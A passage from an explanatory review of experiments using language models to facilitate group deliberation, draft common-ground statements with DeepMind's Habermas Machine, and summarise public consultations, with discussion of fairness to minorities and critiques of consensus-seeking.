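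Of the 46 groups without a facilitator, 15 (32.6%) chose correctly, compared with 26 of the 46 groups (56.5%) with a shared facilitator. Groups with private facilitators also chose correctly 56.5% of the time. The odds of a correct decision were 2.7 times as high with either kind of facilitator, though with so few groups the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 6.3.

There are several possible reasons why this facilitator improved decisions and GPT-4o did not. It was a newer model, and it responded to the conversation instead of posting at fixed intervals. The task was also easier, because one member of each group began by favouring the right candidate, whereas nobody began with the right answer in the city task. Córdova and colleagues suggest that giving all members the same wrong favourite would have made their task harder.

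The facilitator also had two advantages that it would lack in a public debate. Its instructions listed which attributes each member knew about, though not the ratings, so it could direct questions to the right people. Its summaries also counted each candidate's exceptional ratings so far, the number that determines the best candidate. Nearly every participant in the facilitated groups saw at least one summary. The experiment did not test the three interventions separately, so the tally may account for much of the improvement.

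Facilitated groups also had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously for a candidate, right or wrong. Because a correct decision required a unanimous vote, some of the gain may come from groups settling their disagreements rather than judging the candidates better.

### Disagreements without a right answer

The members of a hiring group all earned a bonus if they chose the right candidate, and they agreed on what made a candidate the best. People who disagree about abortion or taxes usually share neither an incentive nor a standard for the best answer. Córdova and colleagues say it is an open question whether their facilitator would help where there is no correct answer.

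Part of the result probably carries over. Arguments about values also depend on facts, and people know things about their own lives that others in the group do not, such as how a new benefit rule would affect a family like theirs. A facilitator that gets quiet members to share such things would be useful in almost any deliberation. But it is doubtful that greater agreement would be an improvement. Facilitated hiring groups sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate, which is good if the candidate is the best one. In a dispute about values, a facilitator with the same effect might leave a minority feeling it had to give way. Deliberative Polls avoid this by never asking participants to agree.

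Arguing against the group is also harder to do fairly on a political question. A devil's advocate in the hiring task has only two other candidates to recommend, but a political question has many possible objections, and somebody has to choose which to raise. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two randomised experiments with a chatroom bot that looked for arguments nobody had made and added them. The bot widened the range of arguments, whether or not participants knew it was an AI. This adds depth, but it gives the model some influence over what counts as a missing argument. The Stanford platform suggests only arguments that people have checked in advance, which is safer, but it can't suggest any that the organisers overlooked.

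Researchers have begun to test AI in group discussions of questions without a right answer. Some have studied groups that divide money among charities with a language model as facilitator. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes an experiment planned for spring 2026 in which about 400 Finnish students would deliberate on the use of AI in universities. The experiment varies whether AI helps the students learn about the issue and whether it helps them bring their viewpoints together.

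### Reflection with a chatbot before the discussion

Another approach uses AI to prepare group members before they talk to each other. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this on three real controversies in the United States: police use of live facial recognition, federal funding for public broadcasters, and a work requirement for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The 1,173 participants first read a short neutral text about one of these policies and said how far they agreed with the policy. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot about their view, some wrote about it alone in answer to similar questions, and the rest watched an unrelated video. They then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes in 391 groups of three, with no AI present.

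The chatbot ran on Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download. It was instructed to help people state their view and the main reason for it, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and think about how an opponent would reason. It was also instructed not to persuade, praise or criticise, and to keep each reply to two or three sentences.

To measure the quality of the discussions, the researchers adapted the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 for scoring parliamentary debates. It draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of what makes a discussion fair and rational. The adapted version scores each message on seven things:

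- whether it responds to what others have written
- how well it justifies its position, from 0 for a bare demand to 3 for at least two complete justifications
- whether the reasons appeal to a particular group's interests or to the common good
- respect for the people whom the policy affects
- respect for other participants' proposals
- respect for counterarguments, from 0 for ignoring them to 3 for openly valuing them
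- attempts to find common ground

The message "I'm against it" scores low on nearly all of these. One participant in the Medicaid discussion suggested fewer hours of light volunteering for people who are ill. That message scores higher because it answers an objection and proposes a compromise. A group's score is the average of its members' relevant messages.

Groups whose members had talked to the chatbot scored higher than those who had watched the video, by d = 0.31, and higher than those who had reflected alone, by d = 0.27. The statistic d, or Cohen's d, expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual scores vary:

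d = (average of one condition − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a group's score and the average. With d = 0.31, about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the middle group in the video condition, compared with 50% if d were zero. The difference was 0.23 points on an index where six of the seven components alone can add up to 13, which is a real but fairly small improvement. Reflecting alone was hardly better than watching the video.

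Having people score some 10,500 messages would have been expensive, so the researchers had Gemma 4 score each message three times. Its scores were consistent from run to run and, on a sample of 108 messages, correlated at 0.70 with human ratings, which is quite good. But the correlation was only 0.05 for respect towards affected groups, even though the model and the human raters gave identical scores to 73% of the relevant messages. Gemma 4 had also prepared some of the participants, so it might have given higher scores to a style of writing it had encouraged. A second Google model ranked the groups similarly, which makes this less likely, though both models may favour some of the same styles.

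The benefit came almost entirely from groups whose members disagreed. In those groups, the effect compared with the video was d = 0.38, while in groups where everyone started on the same side it was close to zero. The second estimate is imprecise because only 88 groups were one-sided, but the pattern makes sense if people use the preparation to answer opponents. It also suggests that organisers should mix people with different views, which a random sample usually does.

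Reflecting with the chatbot seems to have produced some of the effects of discussion before the discussion began. During the seven minutes, 30% of people who talked to the chatbot changed how strongly they agreed with the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the group discussion, people in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount and in the same direction. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer opinions, though they warn that a supposedly neutral chatbot could still do so on other issues. They also cite an earlier study of citizens' juries, in which people's attitudes changed more while they gathered information and reflected than during the formal discussion. That may partly explain why the type of moderator mattered so little in Finland.

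This kind of preparation is easy to extend to a large public because people can do it at home at different times, and a chatbot can talk to a million of them without making anyone wait. But in the experiment, everyone in a group had prepared in the same way, which organisers of a real event could not count on. The experiment doesn't show whether one well-prepared person improves a group in which the others skipped the exercise.

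### Equality of voice

The hiring experiment is the most direct test of whether a facilitator makes people contribute more equally. Córdova and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient of the number of words each member wrote, which is 0 if everyone writes the same amount and rises as a few people write more. It averaged about 0.19 with or without a facilitator, so the better decisions did not come with more equal participation. In a group of three, a coefficient of 0.19 is what results when, for example, one member writes about 48% of the words, another 33% and the last 19%.

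These groups were already fairly equal, so the facilitator had little to correct. Private facilitators nudged only 22% of participants. In the city experiment, where groups were larger, the model helped the quietest members, since more groups heard at least one new fact from everyone. These results suggest that a facilitator can draw out people who would otherwise contribute nothing, but does little to even out contributions among people who are already talking.

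Neither experiment provides much evidence about the inequalities that worry critics of deliberation, such as deference to men or to the better educated. The participants were strangers typing short messages, so they could not hear an accent or see who was older. In the city experiment, they knew one another only as colours such as Blue or Pink. The Japanese comparison used video, which is closer to real conditions, but its evidence on gender is preliminary. After early trials, the Stanford platform's developers chose a plain queue over a weighted one that was slightly more equitable but harder for participants to follow.

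In the chatbot experiment, writing alone mainly raised the scores of people who were already the best contributors, while talking to the chatbot raised scores across the whole range. This finding is exploratory, but if it holds up, guided preparation could narrow the gap between confident and hesitant speakers before they meet.

Some participants in the city experiment were glad when the model called on them, but one felt pressured, "like it singled me out". Participants also rated the model as more distracting than the human facilitators. Private messages avoid the embarrassment of being called on in front of the group, but participants in the hiring experiment rated the shared facilitator better on almost every measure, and some disliked that members got different messages from their private facilitators.

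A facilitator also takes up some of the group's attention. In each ten-minute discussion, GPT-4o wrote about seven messages of 79 words, or around 550 words, while the human facilitators wrote about 80 words in total. In the hiring experiment, a group of three exchanged about 210 words, so the average member wrote about 70, roughly as many as the facilitator could write in one message.

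## AI-drafted statements of common ground

An AI mediator can also help a group without joining its conversation. Human mediators sometimes meet each party to a dispute in private and then propose a text that everyone might accept, a method called caucus mediation. The AI laboratory Google DeepMind has automated this method in the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher whose ideas underlie the Discourse Quality Index. Group members write only to the machine, which returns a group statement, a short text meant to express what they can jointly endorse.

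Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built the system and tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service. Altogether 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part.

### From private opinions to a shared text

Participants worked in groups of about five and took up three questions in an hour, which left roughly 15 minutes for each. Before and after the session, they marked how far they agreed with a position on every question (for example, "Taxes are too high") on a seven-point scale. In between, each question went through the same steps:

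1. Each participant spends five minutes writing a private opinion, usually with reasons. The average opinion is 65 words long.
2. The machine turns the opinions into several draft group statements, normally four.
3. Participants rate how far they agree with each draft and how well argued it is. They also rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the rankings to pick a winner.
4. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winning draft.
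5. The machine writes new drafts from the opinions, the winning draft and the critiques, and participants rate and rank these too.
6. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

In a session on compulsory voting, the winning first draft acknowledged some benefits of the policy but mainly opposed it, according to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the web forum LessWrong that draws on the paper's supplementary materials. The draft also proposed that the government invest in voluntary ways of raising turnout, which no participant had suggested. The revised drafts changed only details. By the end, four of the five members agreed that the government should not fine people for failing to vote, and one still disagreed. Good human mediators also suggest new compromises, but here a policy proposal entered the group's statement without any member arguing for it.

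### How the machine chooses a draft

The machine consists of two language models. Both are versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, that the developers trained further on data from 2,473 people who had gone through the same procedure.

The generative model writes the drafts. The developers trained it in three rounds on statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality. The reward model reads the question, one member's opinion and one draft, and outputs a number r, its prediction of how much that member would like the draft.

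To train the reward model, the developers collected rankings in which participants had put four drafts in order. They split each ranking into pairs (a ranking of four contains six pairs) and fitted the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts two scores into the chance that a person prefers draft s to draft t:

P(s over t) = e^r(s) ÷ (e^r(s) + e^r(t))

The chance is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if s is one point ahead, and 88% if s is two points ahead.

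For a group of five, the generative model writes 16 candidates and the reward model scores each one for every member, which makes 80 scores. The scores predict how each member would rank the candidates. A voting rule then combines the five rankings, and the winner becomes one of the drafts that participants see. The machine repeats this process for each further draft. When the machine revises a statement, the reward model also takes the members' critiques into account.

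People therefore vote only on drafts that have already won a simulated election. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that other systems for combining opinions ask people for their preferences directly, whereas the Habermas Machine infers them at this stage.

In a later paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of the developers report that the simulated election contributed more to high endorsement (how strongly participants say they agree with a statement) than any other part of the system. They also report that the reward model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model with no special training for the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro is old by 2026 standards, so a current model might do better without special training.

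### The Schulze voting rule

Both the simulated elections and the real votes use the Schulze method, which starts by comparing the drafts two at a time.

Suppose seven people rank drafts A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C. Two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B.

| Pair | Who prefers the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | the three who put A first and the two who put C first | A wins 5–2 |
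| B against C | the three who put A first and the two who put B first | B wins 5–2 |
| C against A | the two who put B first and the two who put C first | C wins 4–3 |

Every draft loses to another one, so counting wins cannot determine the winner. The Schulze method also considers indirect victories, using paths from one draft to another in which each draft beats the next. The strength of a path is the smallest number of people on the winning side of any comparison along it.

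A loses to C directly, but A beats B with five votes and B beats C with five votes, so the path from A to C has a strength of 5. C's only path back to A is its direct win, with a strength of 4, so A is ahead of C. A is also ahead of B, because A's direct win has a strength of 5 and B's path back through C has a strength of only 4. A therefore wins, and the method in effect disregards the narrowest of the three results, C's win over A.

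The developers chose the Schulze method partly because near-copies of a draft do not split its vote. This matters when one model writes all 16 candidates from the same five opinions. Suppose four of seven people favour a compromise and three favour a rival draft. If the model writes the compromise twice in slightly different words, and everyone votes only for their favourite, the four might split 2–2 between the two versions and the rival would win with three votes. Under the Schulze method, each version of the compromise still beats the rival 4–3.

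Rankings also prevent people from gaining influence by exaggerating. An earlier version of the machine compared predicted scores instead. The developers object to this because it treats one person's strong preference as directly comparable with another's, so people can gain influence by overstating their views.

However, rankings can disadvantage dissenters. If the reward model predicts scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1 for one draft, and 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4 for another, the first draft wins the election because four of the five members prefer it, although the fifth strongly dislikes it. A rule that protected the least satisfied member would choose the second. Giving everyone an equal vote is one reasonable idea of fairness, but it does not guarantee that a lone dissenter will find the result acceptable.

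### The machine against human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member in each at random to be the mediator. The mediators received instructions on writing good statements and a bonus for each statement their group preferred. The other members then saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated them as better argued. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediator's 105, and participants tended to favour longer texts. But they still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

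The researchers also showed the statements to 155 people who had not been in the groups. These raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and more logical. They thought these statements captured the majority's view better and sounded less like one person's opinion. But their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

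The machine's lead of 56 to 44 over amateur mediators is modest. The human mediators came from the same pool as the participants, much like the untrained facilitators in the experiment on choosing a city, so the result provides little evidence about professionals. The comparison also left out the critique round for both sides, although a professional would normally revise a text after hearing objections. The developers put more weight on speed, since the machine wrote a statement in seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

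Other experiments suggest that the critiques are valuable. In three sets of groups with 1,692 participants in all, people chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. A further experiment with 50 groups tested whether people simply preferred whatever they had worked on longer. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the new drafts came from a version of the machine that had not received them. Participants ranked the drafts that used the critiques higher. Human mediators might also have improved their statements using critiques, so the experiment that included them could understate how well they can do.

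### Changes of opinion

The machine is designed to write statements that people endorse, but participants' views also tended to converge. Tessler and colleagues measured this with an index of group agreement, the gap between the percentage of members on one side of a question and the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20, a 4–1 split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

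On average, the index rose by about eight points, as it would if one group in five moved from a 3–2 split to 4–1 and the others didn't change. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

The researchers tested whether people move closer together just from learning what the others think. A further 372 participants read and rated one another's opinions but received no group statement, and their agreement did not change. Reading one text that combines five opinions seems to bring people together more than reading the five separately.

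Opinions converged to a similar degree in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement to the AI's. This analysis was exploratory and covers only the rounds that the human mediators won, but it suggests that the method of mediation matters more than whether the mediator is a human or an AI. It also suggests that groups can converge without a critique round, since the human mediators did not have one.

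Most participants did not think they had changed their minds. In surveys after each question, they reported moving closer to the group's opinion 30% of the time and not moving 60% of the time. Yet in two thirds of cases they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text did. Some people evidently preferred the statement because it put a view they already held into better words.

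### Majorities and minorities

In about 77% of the rounds in the main experiments, the group began with members on both sides. The majority side gained support in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority side in 20% to 26%, so opinion moved somewhat more often towards the majority.

The researchers then measured how much weight the group statements gave to each side. They used a language tool that converts a text into 768 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. For each question they converted a sentence in favour and a sentence against, and placed every opinion and group statement on a scale between the two. The position of a participant's text on this scale correlated at 0.64 with the same person's rating of the issue, so the method captures people's views only roughly.

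With w as the minority's weight, the model behind the measurement is essentially:

position of the statement = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

In first drafts, the minority's weight, w, averaged 0.29, which matches the minority's average share of the group (29%). After the critiques it rose to 0.36. On a scale where the minority's average position is 0 and the majority's is 100, a typical first draft would sit at 71 and a typical revision at 64. The first drafts probably leaned towards the majority, dissenters criticised them, and the revisions gave the dissenters' views more weight. Participants usually preferred the revision, so this change does not seem to have reduced its support.

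This is good news for political equality, because the minority kept its share of the text despite being outnumbered. But the scale measures only how far a statement leans for or against a proposal, so a statement could score at the right point and still leave out the minority's best reason. The outside raters also saw no difference in how the minority's view fared, which is another reason for caution, although they judged only first drafts.

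### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. To approximate a real citizens' assembly more closely, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that selects people for such events by lottery. It recruited 200 people who resembled the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023, still in small groups, and every group considered the same nine questions.

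The main results held up. Participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as in the earlier experiments, and agreement within groups rose again. Because all the groups had the same questions, the researchers could also see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They did on five of the nine:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
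| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for the first two. Opinion on Brexit did not change, and opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, though the rise could be due to chance.

The shift turned a minority into a majority on asylum and national pride, so its cause matters. All five shifts were towards agreeing with the position as worded. If the machine's statements tended to lean towards "yes", they might have pushed every group that way. The researchers found no significant link between how far a group's statements leaned towards agreement and how far the group moved in that direction. That counts against a slant in the machine, but the sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect.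 Every group in the assembly used the machine, so there was also no comparison group to show how opinions would have moved without it.

The event was an assembly only in a limited sense. Participants heard no expert testimony and had no phase for establishing facts, both standard parts of a citizens' assembly. They spent about 15 minutes on each question, whereas a Deliberative Poll devotes most of a weekend to one subject.

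### What the machine leaves out

The machine does not check facts. If the members of a group share a mistake, as the groups choosing a city did at the start, the machine will probably repeat it in a well-written statement. The developers accept that in real use it would need to be part of a larger process with balanced information and carefully selected participants. In their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they suggest an AI assistant that uses vetted material to answer questions, or a human mediator who edits the machine's first drafts.

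It also leaves out direct exchange. Participants read opposing reasons only in the machine's wording, and they send their critiques to the machine instead of to the people they disagree with. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra compares this to people isolated in pods and doubts that it counts as deliberation, arguing that friction between people helps them understand one another's values. The experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another more, so they cannot settle this. In the surveys, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never said they had felt unwanted pressure to adopt one.

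Privacy also prevents anyone from dominating the conversation, and people may be franker if they don't have to defend an unpopular view in front of others. But the machine gives participants less chance to answer people who hold opposing reasons than a small discussion group does, even a badly run one.

No group in these experiments had more than five members. At that size, people can mediate nearly as well as AI, so AI's potential advantage lies in groups too large for a human to mediate. A newer model could take in a thousand opinions at once, and each participant would still read eight drafts of about 126 words each, which takes around four minutes.

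It is unknown whether the statements would still be good in a large group. The developers warn that optimising for endorsement at that scale might produce short, bland texts, and suggest merging the statements of small groups step by step instead. *Habermolt* (2026), which introduces a later system, identifies human attention as the remaining limit, because each participant must still read, write and come back.

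Equality at a larger scale would depend heavily on the reward model. Each member has one vote in the simulated election, but the model casts it by predicting how that member would rank the drafts. Its predictions may be less accurate for people who write in a non-standard dialect or struggle to put their views into words, and those people would then have less influence without knowing it. People over 65 were underrepresented in the training data. The developers propose showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct them, and having the machine ask a question when a prediction is uncertain. In a group of five, the real votes that follow also offer some protection, although people can choose only among drafts that the predictions have already favoured.

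The design also assumes that people write what they think. Participants in the experiments had little reason to misrepresent their opinions because nothing depended on the result, but people negotiating over a real law would have a reason to.

### Whether agreement is the right aim

Some philosophers object to the machine's purpose, however good its statements are. Alessandro Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions whether the agreement a consensus generator produces is morally inclusive and rational. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the machine is designed as if deliberation must produce agreement.

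In his view, this misreads Habermas. Habermas holds that people who argue in good faith must be open to reaching agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to get their way, but this does not mean that a discussion has to end in agreement. He calls consensus "unattainable" and insists that every decision stay open to challenge. People who discuss a question seriously and conclude that their positions are irreconcilable have still deliberated. Palomo Hernández complains that the machine leaves no room for this outcome.

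Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine treats people's preferences as fixed inputs. Deliberation is supposed to help people work out what they should want by testing their reasons against those of others. With the machine, people only write opinions and judge drafts, and an algorithm looks for the text that best fits their predicted preferences. He thinks that if someone's view then shifts, the change does not come from an argument between equals.

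The group that only read one another's opinions gives this some support. Its members saw each other's arguments and did not converge, so something about the drafted statement brought the other participants closer together. But the statement may have just presented the same arguments better. It also included reasons from several members, and the more a person endorsed it, the more their later view reflected the others' original positions. Palomo Hernández therefore goes too far in suggesting that the machine imposes an agreement, though he is right that nobody had to defend a reason to anyone who doubted it.

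Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record "settled disagreement" rather than a single view, and people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process even if they do not agree with everything in it. Their later paper borrows from linguistics the idea of common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. A statement of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" would meet this standard, and a vote or negotiation could then focus on Y.

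AI-drafted statements can record a group's disagreements, but the machine's training does not particularly favour statements that do. Participants ranked drafts by how much they agreed with them, and endorsement was also measured by personal agreement, so the reward model learned to predict agreement. Suppose a group splits 3–2 on compulsory voting. One draft records the split and gives the reasons on each side. Another says that voting matters and that the government should encourage it. Everybody might agree with the second draft, and it could rank first although it tells a decision-maker almost nothing. This is a risk rather than what usually happened, since Tessler and colleagues found that statements for small groups were informative. To address the risk fully, they would have to train the machine on a different question, such as whether a statement accurately describes the group's agreements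 and disagreements.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, can also pick a draft that the whole group dislikes, because a ranking shows which draft a person likes best but not whether they like any of them. The researchers collected ratings too, which would reveal this. An organiser who used the machine in public should publish the ratings alongside the statement.

How much the objection matters depends on what the group needs. The parties to a contract, the members of a jury and the drafters of a party platform have to settle on one text, so a mediator that looks for wording they can all accept does what they want. A public that disagrees about compulsory voting doesn't need a common text, because it can vote. Deliberative Polls show that people can learn from one another without anyone asking them to agree. The developers describe the machine's statements as proposals for further discussion,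 not binding policies, and that is the most defensible way to use them.

Palomo Hernández also objects that the developers set the agenda. They wrote 175 example questions, had a language model generate 10,000 more, and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, which left about 5,500. He thinks this narrows what counts as political, and that a democratic public should choose its own questions. He concedes that the machine would work equally well on questions that participants had chosen.

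### Later versions of the idea

The developers have released their questions and the participants' data, but when Palomo Hernández wrote in 2025, only their own team had run the machine, and only in experiments. An independent replication with professional mediators, a critique round for both sides and groups larger than five would answer most of the open questions about the original results. Later work has focused instead on changing the system's objective.

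One approach is to protect the member whom a statement satisfies least. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a method that does this while the language model writes the statement, instead of choosing among finished drafts. As the model adds each word, the method considers several continuations and looks for those that would best satisfy that member.

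To estimate how well a statement suits a member, the researchers give a model that member's opinion and calculate the statement's perplexity, which is lower when its wording is more probable given that opinion. A statement's overall score is its perplexity for the member it fits worst. The researchers used this score to compare their method with the original Habermas Machine and with a version that prompts an ordinary language model. In the earlier example, this approach would aim for the draft that four people rated 5 and one rated 4. But the score is a model's estimate, and a member may not endorse a statement just because its wording is probable given their opinion.

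A related approach concerns disputes with only two sides. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) measures how similar in feeling a proposed compromise is to each view and gives the model this measure as feedback, aiming for a compromise about equally close to both. People who judged a selection of the results strongly preferred compromises written with this feedback. The method avoids the problem of outvoted minorities because it balances only two views, but a public rarely divides into just two sides.

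The proposal that answers the critics most directly comes from Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*. Every draft would have to include at least one minority criticism and a "tension" line that names any conflict of values the group has not resolved. Instead of choosing the draft with the most predicted support, the system would calculate:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

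Coverage measures how well a draft reflects each main cluster of opinion. Diversity measures how well it reflects the minority clusters, and erasure is a penalty for leaving out important criticisms. The weights α, β, γ and δ determine how much endorsement, coverage, diversity and erasure count. If β, γ and δ were all zero, the system would maximise only endorsement. Zaghouani wants facilitators and representatives of the participants to agree on limits for the weights before the deliberation starts, because the choice of weights is political.

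Participants could also trace each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it. To test whether a contribution influenced a clause, the system would regenerate the clause without that contribution and check whether the wording changed. Anyone who thought a clause misrepresented them could challenge it, normally up to three times a round, and people whose views were underrepresented would get more challenges. Humans would have the final say on the text.

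This would let dissenters stay visible and object, which the original machine allows only through a single round of critiques. It would also take more of participants' time, and Zaghouani has not yet tested it with people.

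## Summaries of thousands of contributions

The Habermas Machine has mediated only small groups, but governments already use language models on much larger sets of opinions. In 2025, British officials ran a tool called Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. According to Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025), Consult sorted the free-text answers into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the result. The review contributed to the government's decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

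Software like this makes mass participation affordable for the organiser. Whether it also treats contributors equally depends on whose points survive the condensing.

### From separate texts to a summary

The simplest method is to paste every contribution into one prompt and ask the model for a summary. Context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, used to be too small for this. But the largest ones grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025, according to Tessler and colleagues' paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, so 1,000 opinions of 65 words each now fit easily.

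The other method is to sort the contributions first. DSIT's *Consult*, a description by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out the steps that the tool follows:

1. Judge whether each response agrees or disagrees with the proposal.
2. Generate a list of topics from the responses.
3. Merge topics that mean nearly the same thing.
4. Reword any topic that implies a stance, so that the list is neutral.
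5. Go back through the responses and mark which topics each one raises.

Real contributions are messier than the short opinions that people write in experiments. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (Lequeu, Labat and colleagues, 2026) studies free-text answers from France's Great National Debate, which often mix complaints, facts and proposals on several subjects. Five annotators specialising in political science divided 1,231 answers into 2,285 separate points, and one answer contained 11. The researchers then trained small models to split answers into single-topic pieces in the same way, label each part as an observation, a proposal or a reason, and rewrite each piece so that it makes sense on its own. Software that groups similar texts produced better groups from the rewritten pieces than from the originals.

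Rewriting could also help equality by putting everyone's points in the same style, since people with less education or money often write less clearly. But it means a model has altered every contribution before anyone compares them. Lequeu and colleagues also left out answers longer than 600 characters, or roughly 100 words. That is reasonable for a research dataset, but a government that did the same would lose the answers of many of the people who gave the most reasons.

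### Speakers in the middle

Fitting every contribution into a language model's context window does not ensure that each one counts equally. The model gives different weights to different parts of the text as it writes each word. It learns to assign these weights in training, and nothing in the training requires them to be equal across contributors. *MGAL* (2026) tested how well models handle long documents and found that they answered questions about words and paragraphs most accurately when the answer was near the beginning or end, and least accurately when it was in the middle.

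*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) measured how this affects the speakers in a debate. The researchers had five models summarise each of 50 European Parliament debates, 1,242 speeches in total, in one pass. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, which it could not do if the summary left the speaker out. The researchers compared each reconstruction with the original speech.

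Two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured late speakers and left out many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 had much less position bias. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not help. The summaries also represented left-of-centre parties better than others, and speakers of English better than speakers of other languages.

In a public consultation, where many people make the same points, the main concern is how summaries treat uncommon views.

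### DeliberationBank and minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing summaries of ordinary people's opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tipping, refugee policy and tariffs. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions.

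For each summary, the researchers recruited six new people. Each wrote an opinion on the question, then rated how well the summary represented that opinion, how informative and neutral the summary was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it. They also compared it with a second summary. This produced 4,500 sets of human judgements.

People could not rate every summary against every opinion, so the researchers trained a small model on 3,600 human ratings to predict the rest on a scale from 0 to 1. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings it had not seen. That is only moderate, but the best general-purpose language model reached about 0.20.

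The researchers used this judge to compare 18 models. The best, GPT-5 Mini, averaged 0.62 and the worst, a very small Chinese model, 0.55. Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but not between there and the maximum of 300. The researchers conclude that the models don't make use of larger inputs. But 100 random opinions may already contain most of the common points, so that the next 200 mainly repeat them. An average score can't distinguish these explanations, because it hardly changes if a summary leaves out a view that only one person in 100 holds.

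To study minority views directly, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and had the models summarise all 1,000 at once. They counted participants as the minority if they said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. On whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, the minority's opinions scored up to 0.08 lower on representation. On how AI had changed people's lives, the difference was about 0.02.

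One point on the original five-point rating scale equals 0.125 on the converted scale, so a gap of 0.08 is about two thirds of a point and a gap of 0.02 is about a sixth of a point. The gap on tariffs is slightly larger than the difference in average score between the best and worst of the 18 models, so choosing a better model would not obviously remove it.

Some people who think they are in a minority are wrong. One participant who felt unusual had written that more data was needed to judge the tariffs, a view many others shared. The researchers therefore added a second definition of minority opinions, using software to pick out those that differed most in meaning from others on the same side or subject, such as the claim that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. These opinions scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When the researchers picked the same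 proportion of opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the group does not explain the result.

The two definitions identified mostly different people, with an overlap below 10%, yet the summaries represented both groups less well, which makes it more likely that the problem is real. However, the judge is itself a model, and it may give low scores to unusual or hesitant writing for reasons unrelated to how well the summary represents it. Any short summary also has to give less space to rare points than to common ones, so a gap of zero is not a sensible target. DeliberationBank shows that summaries represent people with uncommon views less well, but it does not establish how large a gap would be fair.

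An appendix to *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested two models on 500 and 1,000 opinions and found no meaningful effect of order. However, a version of the paper's abstract on a Stanford website mentions a bias towards opinions in certain positions, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) repeats this claim, which the paper's data do not support. The appendix's finding need not conflict with the European Parliament results. Short opinions on one question often repeat one another, so a model can neglect the middle of the list and lose little. In the European Parliament test, each politician's speech was long and the models were asked for each one by name.

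### Newer models and different themes

Newer models have replaced all 18 that the researchers tested, and the gap may have narrowed. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, used models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but tested them on sorting contributions rather than summarising them. They gave four models 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits.

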